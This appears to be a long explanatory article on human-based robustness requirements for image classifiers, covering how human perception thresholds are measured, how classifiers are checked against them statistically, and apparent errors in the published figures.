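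A component can also pass prediction preservation but lose accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of the originals right and keeps 90% of its labels under minimal change. If it also keeps 90% over the whole tolerated range, it passes with a reliability distance of zero. But the 10% of labels that changed could all have been right before and wrong after. Accuracy would then fall from 95% to 85%, and the classifier would fail correctness preservation by ten percentage points.

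Under these bounds, a pass means that accuracy over the same pairs can't fall by more than 1 minus the baseline score. A baseline of 90% allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points, while a baseline of 99.6% allows at most 0.4. A pass guarantees that correctness is preserved only if the baseline is 100%, which is another reason to publish the baseline.

Correctness preservation also does not guarantee stable predictions. In their poster on the two requirements, Hu and colleagues point out that a component could satisfy it while correctly recognising different objects before and after the change. That might be acceptable in a program that counts cars in archived photographs, but it seems more worrying in a moving vehicle, where software may need to follow the same pedestrian as the light changes.

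### Averages and rare severe failures

Both m and s are averages, so a component can pass while failing badly on a few images. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 street scenes show a pedestrian in the road. Under minimal change, a classifier changes 10 of its labels, all on scenes where an error would do no harm. In a second test, over the whole tolerated range, it again changes 10 labels, but this time it misses 10 pedestrians that it had recognised. Since s is 99% in both tests, the classifier passes prediction preservation even though it now misses half the pedestrians. It could also pass correctness preservation with the same 10 misses if the changes to the images corrected 10 errors on other scenes, because accuracy would stay the same. It would then fail prediction preservation, however, because 20 labels would have changed.

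An average also hides where in the range the failures occur. *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) gives the example of a model that works well on images rotated by less than 10 degrees and much worse beyond that. Its average score depends mainly on how many of the test images have larger rotations. A tester who samples mostly light frost will also get a better score than one who samples mostly heavy frost, even with the same component and the same limit. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues estimate performance separately at each level of Δv and plot it as a curve.

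A stricter alternative requires a correct output, or an unchanged one, for every original and every change within the limit. Diochnos and colleagues mainly study the correctness version, in which a classifier fails on an original if any allowed change leads to an error. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of random 10,000-bit strings, their results imply that about half of all such strings are within roughly 117 bit changes of a string it gets wrong. The classifier would therefore fail this requirement on about half its inputs if the limit were 117 bits.

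Now suppose a tester flips 117 bits at random. The result is another random string, so the classifier is still wrong on only 1% of such strings and meets the averaged requirement exactly. This result shows how much the two kinds of requirement can differ, although photographs aren't random bits and Diochnos and colleagues don't extend their result to images.

An every-input requirement makes most sense against an attacker, who will look for the one change that works, rather than against frost or sensor noise, which aren't chosen to cause errors. Shen and colleagues use averages because distortions tailored to confuse a classifier are small, while real-world changes often cover a much larger range. The human evidence also supports only an averaged requirement. People make mistakes within the tolerated range too, and t_c marks only where their average performance measurably falls. Requiring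 a correct answer for every image up to t_c would therefore demand more of the component than the experiments show people can do.

Worst-case accuracy, which Liao describes as a common measure, is a compromise. The tester applies a fixed list of changes to each image and counts the image as a success only if the model is right on every version. If a classifier fails on one of ten versions of every image, its average accuracy is 90% but its worst-case accuracy is 0%. An engineer concerned about pedestrians could also keep the averages but apply the requirement to pedestrians separately, or to narrow bands of Δv, so that good results on other images couldn't compensate for the losses.

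### Using the requirements with and without labels

Engineers who have a labelled test set before release have little reason to skip either requirement. The case for checking that predictions are preserved is strongest once the system is in operation, because its cameras record many images that nobody has labelled. A program can add artificial frost to a recorded image, run the component on both versions and count how often the predicted label changes. Shen and colleagues suggest that low consistency in such a test raises doubts about when to trust the component's predictions.

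Comparing predictions before and after a transformation can also reduce labelling. If the transformation doesn't change the true labels, only inputs whose predictions change can affect the loss of accuracy. If 100 out of 1,000 predictions change, an annotator needs to label only those 100 original inputs to find the exact loss. Those labels don't give the accuracy itself, because the component could still be wrong about any of the other 900.

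The test needs both versions of each image, so a program can't run it directly on photographs taken through real frost. The limits also apply only to images similar to those in the human experiments. Hu and colleagues give the example of reusing the limits for road scenes from the same geographic area, taken by cameras with the same resolution and image quality. A company that moves its cars to a new country could therefore avoid labelling the new images but might still need new experiments with people.

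### Metamorphic and invariance testing

Software engineers had a way to test programs without knowing the right answers long before these requirements. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains this method, metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. The tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relation. For example, a tester can check that a program that squares numbers gives the same result for 7 and −7 without knowing that the answer is 49.

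Prediction preservation is based on the same idea as metamorphic testing. If a change to an input leaves its true label the same but changes the component's label, at least one of the component's two labels must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. This is useful when labels are hard to obtain. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) uses metamorphic testing to avoid annotating people's poses by hand, and *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses it because labelled underwater images are scarce. Like prediction preservation, metamorphic testing can miss errors, because a program can satisfy the expected relation and still be wrong, as *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) warns.

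A metamorphic test usually passes or fails each pair, so the tester has to decide how much difference to allow. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) finds that requiring exactly equal detections is too strict, because slight shifts in the detected positions cause many false alarms. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts differences into minor, small, moderate and large, counts only the last two as violations, and leaves experts in the application to set the boundaries. Hu and colleagues compare the overall rate of change with the component's own rate under minimal change, rather than judging each pair.

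They also limit the changes to those that people tolerate, whereas the metamorphic tests they compare their work with consider every parameter value of a transformation. Without such a limit, a test may report a fault in the component when the change altered the content. Terragni's group examined 937 apparent violations by language models and found that only about 62% were real faults, partly because some rewordings had changed the meaning. Frost so thick that nobody could recognise the car would cause a similar false alarm. A limit based on human performance should remove many of these false alarms, though probably not all, because Δv can miss damage to a small object.

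The two approaches also choose their test images differently. The underwater study uses a search algorithm to find small sets of transformations that make a model fail, and finds more failures than random sampling does. The search is good for finding faults, but the failure rate in a deliberately difficult set doesn't measure how often the component would fail in use. To estimate that, a tester needs samples from a stated distribution, such as P_T.

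Invariance testing checks whether a model's output stays the same when its input is transformed. Liao's formal definition covers every possible input and every pair of transformations in a chosen set, so it compares transformed versions with each other as well as with the original. Nobody can run that many tests, so researchers report scores on a finite sample. Equivariant outputs need a different check. When *TigAug* (2025) alters the position or colour of a traffic light in an image, the detector's output should change to match.

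Invariance isn't always desirable. Liao gives the example of a model that judges the size of vegetables, which would be useless if its output didn't depend on size. Frost on a car's windshield could be a similar case. It shouldn't change a pedestrian detector's output, but it should change the output of a component that warns of poor visibility.

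## Experiments with people that set the tolerated range

The thresholds t_c and t_p mark the amount of visual change at which people start to do worse. To find them, Hu and colleagues showed changed images to about 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, and recorded their answers in 2022.

### The car experiment

Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose "car" or "not a car". A patch of random noise, called a mask, appeared between images. The brain normally keeps processing a picture after it disappears, as later stages of vision feed back to earlier ones. The mask cuts this short. The design follows a 2018 comparison of people and neural networks by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues made sure the images covered all the values of Δv that each transformation can reach, and they also collected answers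 for the original images.

The experiments also needed people's answers for the original photographs, because some people misidentify even a clear photograph when they see it for a fifth of a second. Without a score for the originals under the same time limit, nobody could tell how many of the errors were due to frost rather than the short viewing time.

Hu and colleagues used a pool of 26,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and half of them showed cars. For each of the eight transformations, they made 1,000 pairs of original and changed images. Five people labelled each image, which gave 40,000 answers for changed images and 40,000 for originals, or about 40 answers per participant. According to *Obtaining Human Experiment Data*, the group's online notes, participants received the images in batches of 20. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, and the results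 include only participants who passed both a qualification test and later checks for careless answers.

The group also ran a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, with brightness, contrast, frost and JPEG compression. Earlier work on robustness uses the same images, so the results could be compared.

Hu and colleagues argue that such experiments require little effort. They estimate 1,000 seconds per transformation (5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each), against about 600,000 seconds to label a training set of 100,000 images. However, the 0.2 seconds covers only the time each image is shown. Shen and colleagues later put the time for 2,000 images with five viewers each at about 5.55 hours, or about two seconds per answer. One transformation in the car experiment also involved 2,000 images, counting the originals, so 20,000 seconds is a fairer estimate. That is still only a thirtieth of the labelling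 time, but it recurs for each new transformation, task and source of images.

### From answers to a threshold

To find t_c for one transformation, Hu and colleagues

1. calculate Δv for every pair and sort the pairs into intervals of equal width between 0 and 1;
2. work out the share of correct answers in each interval;
3. fit a smooth curve through these shares, to reduce the effect of chance and outliers;
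4. use a one-sided binomial test in each interval to check whether people did worse than on the originals; and
5. take the upper end of the first interval with a significant drop as t_c.

A binomial test gives the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a score at least this low if people's true accuracy had not changed. Researchers usually call a drop significant when p is below 0.05. The procedure for t_p is the same, except that it uses the share of answers that match the answers for the originals, and the baseline is the mildest 5% of changes instead of the originals.

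Whether an experiment finds a "measurable effect on people" depends partly on how much data it collects. Suppose people get 95% of the originals right. With 50 answers in an interval, the test detects a drop only if accuracy falls to 88% or lower. With 500 answers, it detects a drop to about 93%. A small experiment will therefore tend to find a higher threshold than a large one, even if the participants see equally well.

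Other features of the method lower the threshold. The test treats all answers as independent, but five people looking at the same awkward photograph may well make the same mistake, so the evidence for a drop can look stronger than it is. Testing many intervals and stopping at the first significant one also makes false alarms more likely, although the smoothing should remove some of them. It's hard to tell whether the net effect is to raise or lower the threshold, partly because the paper doesn't give the number of intervals.

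### A probable misprint in the rule

Step 5 above follows the method's stated aim, which is to find where human performance "drops statistically significantly". The rule printed in the paper instead selects the smallest threshold for which p is *at least* 0.05.

Taken literally, this procedure can't have produced the published thresholds, which run from 0.28 to 0.98. People do about as well under the mildest changes as on the originals, so p should already be well above 0.05 in the first interval. The procedure would stop there and return a threshold close to zero for nearly every transformation. The paper also describes p as the probability that performance is below the original level. On that reading, p would be around one half if nothing had changed, which is also above 0.05, so the procedure would still stop in the first interval.

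The simplest explanation is that the inequality is printed the wrong way round. The same passage also mislabels t_p as t_c in the sentence about t_p. A later description of the method, in *Reliability Requirements*, also supports the usual rule, because there the test checks whether performance on transformed images is below that on the originals "with sufficient statistical significance".

The group's released code for checking models can't show which inequality the group used because, as *Requirement checking method* explains, it starts from requirements whose thresholds are already set. Only the implementation of the estimating method, which *Overview of our requirement instantiation and checking methods* lists separately, could confirm the inequality.

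### The published thresholds

Hu and colleagues give these thresholds for recognising cars:

| Transformation | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
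| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Most of the ImageNet thresholds are high. For defocus blur, the tolerated range covers nearly the whole scale, which fits the earlier example of a car that people could recognise at a Δv of 0.985. The lowest thresholds are the t_p of 0.28 for contrast and both thresholds for colour jitter, at 0.48. The colour jitter thresholds may be low because the software calculates VIF from brightness alone. Δv would then leave out the change in colour, and people would start to fail while the score was still fairly low. This is a guess, and the much higher t_c for RGB shift, which also alters colour, counts against it.

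The paper gives inconsistent thresholds for brightness. Its table lists 0.87 for both, while its text gives 0.80 for correctness and 0.86 for predictions. The difference of 0.07 in t_c could change whether a component passes, because it adds some of the most heavily altered images to the test. Anyone using the brightness requirement should recalculate the thresholds from the human answers, which Hu and colleagues have released.

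### Why frost and contrast have two different thresholds

For frost on ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy drops at 0.84 but their consistency drops only at 0.91. People can't become less accurate without changing some of their answers, so this difference probably comes from how the experiment measures consistency.

Because no participant saw two versions of a photograph, the answers for the original and for the frosted version come from different people. The human score for preserved predictions therefore measures agreement between viewers, who disagree even about clear images. If each viewer is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, two viewers will give the same answer to a clear image only 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). If frost lowers accuracy to 90%, someone who saw the original and someone who saw the frosted version will agree 86% of the time.

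Accuracy has fallen by 5 points and agreement by 4.5, but the fall in agreement is harder to detect because agreement started further from 100%. In an interval with 100 answers, the fall in accuracy is significant (p is about 0.03) and the fall in agreement isn't (p is about 0.09). The frost would have to be thicker for the test to detect a loss of consistency, so t_p would be higher than t_c.

The results of Shen and colleagues support the idea that ordinary disagreement lowers the human score. All the networks they tested were more consistent than people under very slight Gaussian noise. A network that always gives the same output for the same image has an advantage in consistency that has little to do with the quality of its perception.

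Contrast on ImageNet shows the opposite pattern, with 0.77 for correctness and only 0.28 for predictions. As contrast changed, people's answers apparently became less consistent long before they became less accurate. With only two possible labels, this would require new errors on some photographs to cancel out corrections on others. A contrast change might do this by, for example, making dark cars harder to pick out and pale ones easier.

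Chance may be a better explanation. The baseline for t_c comes from 5,000 answers to original images, so its standard error is only about 0.3 percentage points if accuracy is 95%. The baseline for t_p comes from the mildest 5% of the pairs, which is 50 pairs with 250 answers to the changed images, so its standard error is nearly 2 points if agreement is around 90%. If those 50 pairs happened to contain easy photographs, the baseline would be too high, and people would seem to become inconsistent at milder changes than they really do.

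The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the gap isn't a stable effect of contrast, because t_p (0.86) is higher than t_c (0.63) there. Of the twelve pairs of thresholds, six are equal, t_p is higher in three and t_c is higher in three. An engineer who uses the 0.28 threshold will test predictions over little more than a third of the range in which people keep their accuracy. Repeating the contrast experiment before using that threshold would be sensible.

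### Reusing thresholds for new images

Experiments with people would be of little use if they had to be repeated for every new set of photographs. To test whether the thresholds depend on the particular photographs, Hu and colleagues fitted the curves again to two random subsets, each with 60% of the images in the experiment. They treated two curves as similar if their 83% confidence intervals overlapped. (For two independent estimates of similar precision, 83% intervals stop overlapping at roughly the point where the difference becomes significant at the 5% level.) The curves for all eight transformations were similar by this criterion.

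This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Each subset is drawn from the full set it is compared with, and two random 60% subsets will share about 60% of their images, so their curves would look similar even if new photographs gave somewhat different results. Similar curves also don't guarantee the same threshold, because a drop is harder to detect with fewer answers. A better test would be to split the images into two separate halves and estimate t_c and t_p from each.

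The thresholds don't carry over from one source of images to another. All four values of t_c that Hu and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10 are lower than the ImageNet values, and for JPEG compression the threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.60. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and look blurry to people even unaltered. Δv measures the share of visual information lost, so a large photograph can lose 90% of its detail and still show a car, while a tiny one starts with much less detail. A tester who applied the ImageNet threshold for frost to CIFAR-10 would require a classifier to handle images on which people were already failing.

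Each threshold is also specific to one task, so a company that wanted its component to recognise pedestrians as well as cars would need new experiments.

### Fourteen corruptions and two families

Shen and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of corruption, first released in 2024 and published at a computer vision conference in 2025. Participants again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with a noise mask between images, but they chose among 16 everyday categories. They gave about 70,000 answers for corrupted images and 50,000 for originals. Each participant gave only about 16 answers because the experiment was meant to measure the average person and limit any one participant's influence.

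Failures are easier to detect with 16 categories than in the two-way car task, because someone who can't make out the image will guess correctly only one time in 16 instead of half the time. Suppose that frost makes one image in ten unrecognisable, and that people would otherwise get 95% right. Accuracy then falls by almost 9 percentage points with 16 categories, but by only 4.5 in the car task. Hu and colleagues adopted the two-way choice to fit their budget, and it probably makes some of their thresholds too high.

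Shen and colleagues report curves of human performance instead of thresholds. On each curve, performance declines slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point. For Gaussian noise, people lose accuracy quickly between a Δv of 0.8 and 1. The car experiment gave a threshold of 0.91 for the same noise, which is a little later, as one would expect from an easier task. The agreement is rough, but it suggests that the high thresholds aren't just an accident of the first experiment.

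The position of the turning point differs between corruptions, though not always. Using the same 83% intervals, Shen and colleagues found two families within which the human curves can't be told apart:

- noise: shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform noise;
- blur: plain, median, Gaussian, glass and defocus blur.

Motion blur, hue and saturation changes, colour jitter, brightness and frost each had their own curve. An engineer could therefore measure people once for noise, once for the other blurs and once for each of these five, covering all 14 corruptions with seven experiments. Someone has to check which corruptions share a curve, because going by name would have wrongly grouped motion blur with the other blurs. This shortcut applies only to the experiments with people. Networks can react differently to two kinds of noise that affect people equally, so testers still have to run the component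 on each.

Shen and colleagues suggest a quick way to find more such families. Participants see corrupted images and say whether the same corruption produced them. If their answers are no better than guessing, the two corruptions are probably similar enough to share human data. The test takes about five minutes instead of 5.55 hours. It can miss corruptions that look different but impair recognition equally, which only leads to some unnecessary experiments. Inattentive participants are a more serious risk, because they would also do no better than guessing, and the engineer would then reuse a threshold where it doesn't apply. Shen and colleagues recommend participants with normal eyesight and some knowledge of image corruption.

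### The case for a human standard

Hu and colleagues' main argument is that perception components take over tasks that people now do. If a driver can still recognise a car through a frosted windshield, passengers can reasonably expect the same of the machine that replaces the driver. Experiments with people also take the decision about how much frost is too much away from whoever built the component. Without an outside standard, the tester has to make that decision and could choose an amount that the component happens to handle.

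Hu and colleagues accept that human performance may seem too hard for a machine to match, but they keep it as the standard. They cite guidelines for fair comparison by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who has argued that a difference in scores may reflect different working conditions rather than different abilities. The 200-millisecond limit is meant to equalise the conditions. Many image classifiers process a picture in a single pass from input to output, and a brief glimpse followed by a mask leaves people little time to do more than that.

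Showing people an image for only 200 milliseconds makes sense for a scientist who wants to know whether networks see as well as people do, but it is less convincing as a basis for a safety requirement. A driver who isn't sure what is ahead can keep looking, slow down, or lean forward to see past the frost. A pedestrian's safety depends on whether a driver who can do all of this would notice the pedestrian in time. A threshold based on such a brief glimpse may therefore be too low, and a component could meet the requirement while failing on images that a real driver would have understood.

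Other features of the experiments probably make the thresholds too high. The participants knew that a question about the image was coming and had nothing else to do. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, large enough to see easily, whereas a driver may have to notice a distant child among parked cars. Drivers also see a moving scene, which can make detection easier when something emerges from behind a patch of frost, or harder when there is too much to watch. Since these effects work in opposite directions, it isn't safe to assume that the published thresholds are cautious.

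### Which people, and which tasks

Mechanical Turk workers are a reasonable sample for testing car recognition, since most adults can recognise cars. But the screening tests were meant to catch misunderstanding and spam rather than poor eyesight. Participants also worked online, presumably on many different screens, and a dim or badly adjusted screen would most affect the results for changes in brightness and contrast.

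For expert tasks, the method could fail completely if the participants are untrained. The threshold measures how far people's accuracy falls from their accuracy on the original images, so it is meaningful only if they do well on the originals. Crowdworkers looking for tumours in X-ray images would be guessing on the originals and still guessing after heavy blur. Their accuracy would never drop, so the result would be that people tolerate any amount of blur. A requirement for medical images would need radiologists as participants, and one for a landing system would need pilots.

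People also differ. *Acceptance Levels for Image Quality Factors* (2026) describes an experiment to set standard tolerance levels for photographs, and warns that these levels may depend on the application and the individual. The warning also applies to finding a pedestrian in a photograph, though that is a different task from judging whether the photograph is acceptable. The car experiment collected too few answers from each person to estimate individual thresholds. Some sharp-eyed viewers could cope with much heavier frost than its averages suggest, and a safety engineer might prefer to use those viewers as the standard.

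The human standard is least helpful where people see badly, such as in thick fog at night, when drivers may miss a pedestrian. The tolerated range ends at about the point where people begin to fail, so the requirement does not cover some of the conditions where a better-than-human system would save the most lives. For those conditions, engineers need another basis for a requirement, such as an acceptable accident rate.

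A similar problem arises with sensors that detect things people can't. Radar can detect a car through fog, and a thermal camera can show a warm body in the dark. People could look at thermal images in an experiment, but how much noise they tolerate in unfamiliar images is a poor guide to how much a component trained on such images should tolerate. For these sensors, human performance can at most set a minimum for the whole system.

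For ordinary cameras, a more relevant experiment would have licensed drivers watch road video from the car's own camera, with increasing amounts of frost, and press a pedal when they saw a hazard. It would take longer than sorting photographs and cost more per answer, but it would measure the range of frost in which a driver can still do the job the machine is taking over.

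## Tests of image classifiers against the requirements

Once experiments with people have set a threshold, a program can check a classifier without further human judgement. Hu and colleagues built such a program and ran it on 13 image classifiers in 2022, and none passed. The program's rule for passing is stricter than it looks, so how much this result means depends on the statistics of the check.

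### How the check works

Nobody can test every possible image, so Hu and colleagues estimate the reliability distance from samples. Their program

1. draws a batch of k photographs at random from a test collection, and may draw the same photograph more than once;
2. alters each photograph with random settings that keep the visual change within t_c or t_p;
3. runs the classifier and scores the batch;
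4. repeats this for n batches, then takes the mean and the standard deviation of the batch scores; and
5. subtracts the mean achieved score from the mean required score, which gives the estimated distance, and combines the two standard deviations into one figure, σ, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

The classifier passes if the estimated distance plus 1.645σ is zero or less. Under a normal distribution, an estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value only 5% of the time, so a pass gives 95% confidence that the true distance is no greater than zero. To check whether n is large enough, the tester runs the whole procedure twice with different random numbers and compares the results.

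### ResNet50 under Gaussian noise

Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50 on 200 batches of 50 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, with Gaussian noise added up to the threshold of 0.91. For correctness preservation, the estimated distance was 0.0045 (a loss of 0.45 percentage points) and σ was 0.0061. ResNet50 fails this requirement because the upper bound, 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145, is above zero. It also fails prediction preservation, with an upper bound of 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085.

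Failing here means only that the test has not shown ResNet50 to comply. Showing a breach would require a *lower* bound above zero. If 0.0061 is the right error, the lower bound for correctness is about −0.0055, so the true distance could be on either side of zero.

It isn't clear that 0.0061 is the right error, though. The paper defines σ as the standard deviation of the batch values, which measures how much the score varies from one batch of 50 to the next. A confidence bound on the overall distance needs the error of the mean of all 200 batches, which is smaller by a factor of √200, or about 14. The choice decides whether the data show a breach:

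| Interpretation | Error of the mean distance | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0061 is already the error of the mean | 0.0061 | −0.0055 | 0.0145 | Neither compliance nor breach shown |
| 0.0061 is the spread between batches | 0.0004 | 0.0038 | 0.0052 | Breach shown |
| Error calculated for 10,000 independent pairs | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 | Breach shown |

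The last row uses only the published accuracies, 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% with noise, and the standard formula for the error of a percentage. By that formula, the distance should vary by about 0.017 between batches of 50 photographs. The published 0.0061 matches neither 0.017 nor 0.0012. It would fit batches of about 370, but its origin is unclear.

Even 0.0012 probably overstates the error of the distance, because the calculation assumes that the original and noisy images are unrelated. They show the same scenes, and ResNet50 often misclassifies the noisy version of a photograph that it misclassified when clear. It changed only 0.51% of its predictions over the same range of noise, which puts the error at about 0.0007. ResNet50 therefore very likely breached the requirement, by slightly less than half a percentage point.

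Using the spread between batches in the rule would also make the result depend on the batch size. With batches of 50, the score on clear photographs alone has a standard deviation of about 0.0097, so a classifier would have to score about 1.6 percentage points higher on noisy photographs than on clear ones to pass. ResNet50 classifies 99.53% of the clear ones correctly, so it could improve by at most 0.47 points and would fail even if it classified every noisy photograph correctly.

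### A component exactly on target

The rule is hard to pass even with the correct standard error. Suppose that noise has no effect on a classifier's accuracy, so its true distance is zero. The estimate varies around zero, and the classifier passes only if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below zero, which happens about 5% of the time. Testing more photographs shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the chance of passing.

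A classifier can meet the written requirement with a distance of zero, but to pass the check reliably it needs a distance below zero, which means doing better on damaged images than on the originals. Few classifiers will do so, since frost and noise seldom make a car easier to recognise.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an established one. They choose a margin in advance, a loss small enough to accept, and test whether the upper bound on the loss is below it. With a margin of half a percentage point and a standard error of 0.0012, a classifier exactly on target would pass about 99% of the time, and one that was truly half a point worse would pass only 5% of the time. ResNet50, with an upper bound of 0.0065, would fail at a margin of half a point and pass at a margin of one point. If the standard error were 0.0061, an on-target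 classifier would pass only about half the time even with a one-point margin, and the tester would need more data.

The margin, like the other limits in a requirement, has to suit the component's use. The tester should also set it before seeing any results, or it could end up just above the favoured classifier's score.

### Thirteen classifiers in 2022

Hu and colleagues tested six classifiers on ImageNet photographs and seven on CIFAR-10, each with four transformations. The task was to distinguish cars from everything else. This makes all the accuracies high, because a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat in a frosted image is still correct that the image does not show a car.

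| | ImageNet (6 classifiers) | CIFAR-10 (7 classifiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability distance, correctness | 0.1 to 0.5 points | 0.8 to 8.0 points |
| Reliability distance, predictions | −0.5 to 0.6 points | 1.7 to 10.3 points |

These ranges use distances recalculated from the published scores. One printed distance is ten times too large. For a classifier called ANT_SIN under defocus blur, the paper gives 0.053, but the accuracies differ by 0.0053.

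No classifier satisfied either requirement with 95% confidence. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on images covering the whole range of changes that people tolerate. That probably explains the large shortfalls on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where classifiers fell short by a few tenths of a point, the passing rule may matter as much as the classifiers do.

Seven of the 24 ImageNet results for prediction preservation have a distance below zero, which is why Hu and colleagues describe several classifiers as close to meeting that requirement. The most negative result is doubtful. Under changed brightness, ANT_SIN apparently kept 99.3% of its labels when the change was minimal (the baseline) and 99.8% over the whole range, a distance of −0.005. The other 23 baselines are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be if each came from 500 pairs (5% of 10,000). Since 99.8% fits that pattern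 and 99.3% doesn't, the two figures may have been swapped. If so, ANT_SIN's distance would be +0.005, one of the worst on ImageNet.

### When the ranking depends on one label

The paper's larger claim is that its check finds weaknesses that older benchmarks miss. It mainly compares the check with ImageNet-C, which alters ImageNet photographs at five preset strengths for each kind of corruption. Under Gaussian noise, resnext101_a+d had the highest ImageNet-C accuracy of the six classifiers. It also ranked first on correctness preservation but fifth on prediction preservation, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it is accurate but inconsistent.

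resnext101_a+d came fifth even though it kept 99.7% of its labels over the tolerated range, more than any of the other five classifiers. It ranked low because its baseline under minimal change was 99.8%, while the others had 99.6%. If each baseline comes from 500 pairs, that difference is a single label. With a 99.6% baseline, resnext101_a+d would have a distance of −0.001 and come first.

Ranking by distance also penalises accuracy on clear photographs. Under changed brightness, resnext101_a+d classified 99.53% of the altered images correctly and its nearest rival 99.47%, but the rival ranks higher because it did worse on the originals and so its accuracy fell less. The distance is suitable for checking one classifier against its own requirement, but an engineer choosing between classifiers should compare the scores themselves.

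The paper's text and table disagree about the most prominent example on CIFAR-10. A classifier called RLAT came first on the older benchmark for JPEG compression, and according to the text it came last on the new check. In the table, it is fifth of seven on correctness and first on predictions. The table's figures are also inconsistent with each other. RLAT's accuracy falls by 4.8 points, but only 2.3% of its predictions change. Both thresholds for JPEG on CIFAR-10 are 0.60, so the two figures cover the same range, and accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that change. A related classifier, RLATAugMixNoJSD, has more changed predictions than its error rates allow. Swapping the two classifiers' figures would remove most of the conflict and put RLAT last on predictions, as in the text, but RLATAugMixNoJSD would then no longer be an example of an accurate but inconsistent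 classifier. Someone would have to run the check again to find the correct figures.

Differences of a tenth of a point in these rankings therefore mean little, but none of this undermines the idea of testing over the tolerated range.

### Gaps in ImageNet-C

Two years later, Shen and colleagues criticized ImageNet-C more firmly. They compared its coverage of the Δv scale with that of their own randomly generated test sets. They divided the scale into 40 equal intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 test images.

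| Corruption | Share of the scale covered by ImageNet-C | Share covered by the random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption, but its five preset strengths leave large gaps in coverage that more photographs wouldn't fill. For Gaussian noise, almost none of its images have a Δv below 0.5. These gaps can hide differences between classifiers. Two versions of a classifier called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noisy images, but the newer one did better once the test included milder noise.

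### Comparing classifiers with people

Shen and colleagues summarise each classifier's curve of accuracy against Δv by the area under it, which is the average accuracy over the whole scale. This weights every level of damage equally, whatever the mix of test images. They summarise consistency the same way.

To compare a classifier with people, they draw both curves. Let h(v) be human performance at visual change v and m(v) the classifier's performance. Let H and M be the areas under the two curves. The two indices are

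- Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) = 1 − (area where h is above m) / H
- Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) = (area where m is above h) / M

Suppose people get 90% right up to a Δv of 0.8 and 50% beyond it, while a classifier gets 85% and 60% over the same ranges. The area under the human accuracy curve is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82, and the area under the classifier's is 0.80. People are more accurate by 0.05 over the first four-fifths of the scale, an area of 0.04, so HMRI is 1 − 0.04/0.82, or about 0.95. The classifier is more accurate by 0.10 over the last fifth, an area of 0.02, so MRSI is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025. HMRI reaches 1 only if the classifier does at least as well as the average person at every level of Δv.

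This standard differs from correctness preservation. A classifier that gets 70% right at every level of frost satisfies correctness preservation, because frost doesn't lower its accuracy, but its HMRI is well below 1 if people get 90% right. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 99% to 95% over the tolerated range violates correctness preservation even if people never exceed 94%. The indices also cover damage beyond the tolerated range, where the requirements don't apply.

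Shen and colleagues tested 21 classifiers. No classifier matched human accuracy over the whole scale, and the largest gaps were for blur. Vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, generally came closest to human accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, DINOv2-giant, DeiT-B and a version of ConvNeXt-L were more accurate than people above a Δv of about 0.85 but less accurate at some milder levels, where people still see well.

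Those three matched or beat human consistency at every level of Gaussian noise, though disagreement between viewers lowers the human score. When the noise was heavy (Δv above 0.8), the 21 classifiers generally handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise, although people handle the two equally well. In uniform noise, every offset within a range is equally likely.

### What retraining can fix

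If a classifier fails because it has never seen heavily damaged images, training on such images should help. Shen and colleagues tried this with about 12,000 training photographs and found that five passes through them were usually enough for some progress. These are the HMRI scores for accuracy:

| Corruption | Standard ResNet50, before | After | ResNet50 trained to rely less on texture, before | After |
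|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.635 | 0.828 | 0.624 | 0.774 |
| Frost | 0.521 | 0.690 | 0.512 | 0.625 |
| Glass blur | 0.569 | 0.770 | 0.407 | 0.687 |

These are large gains for little training, though all the scores are still well below 1. The tests also used the same corruptions as the training, so they don't show how well the classifiers would perform on other kinds of corruption.

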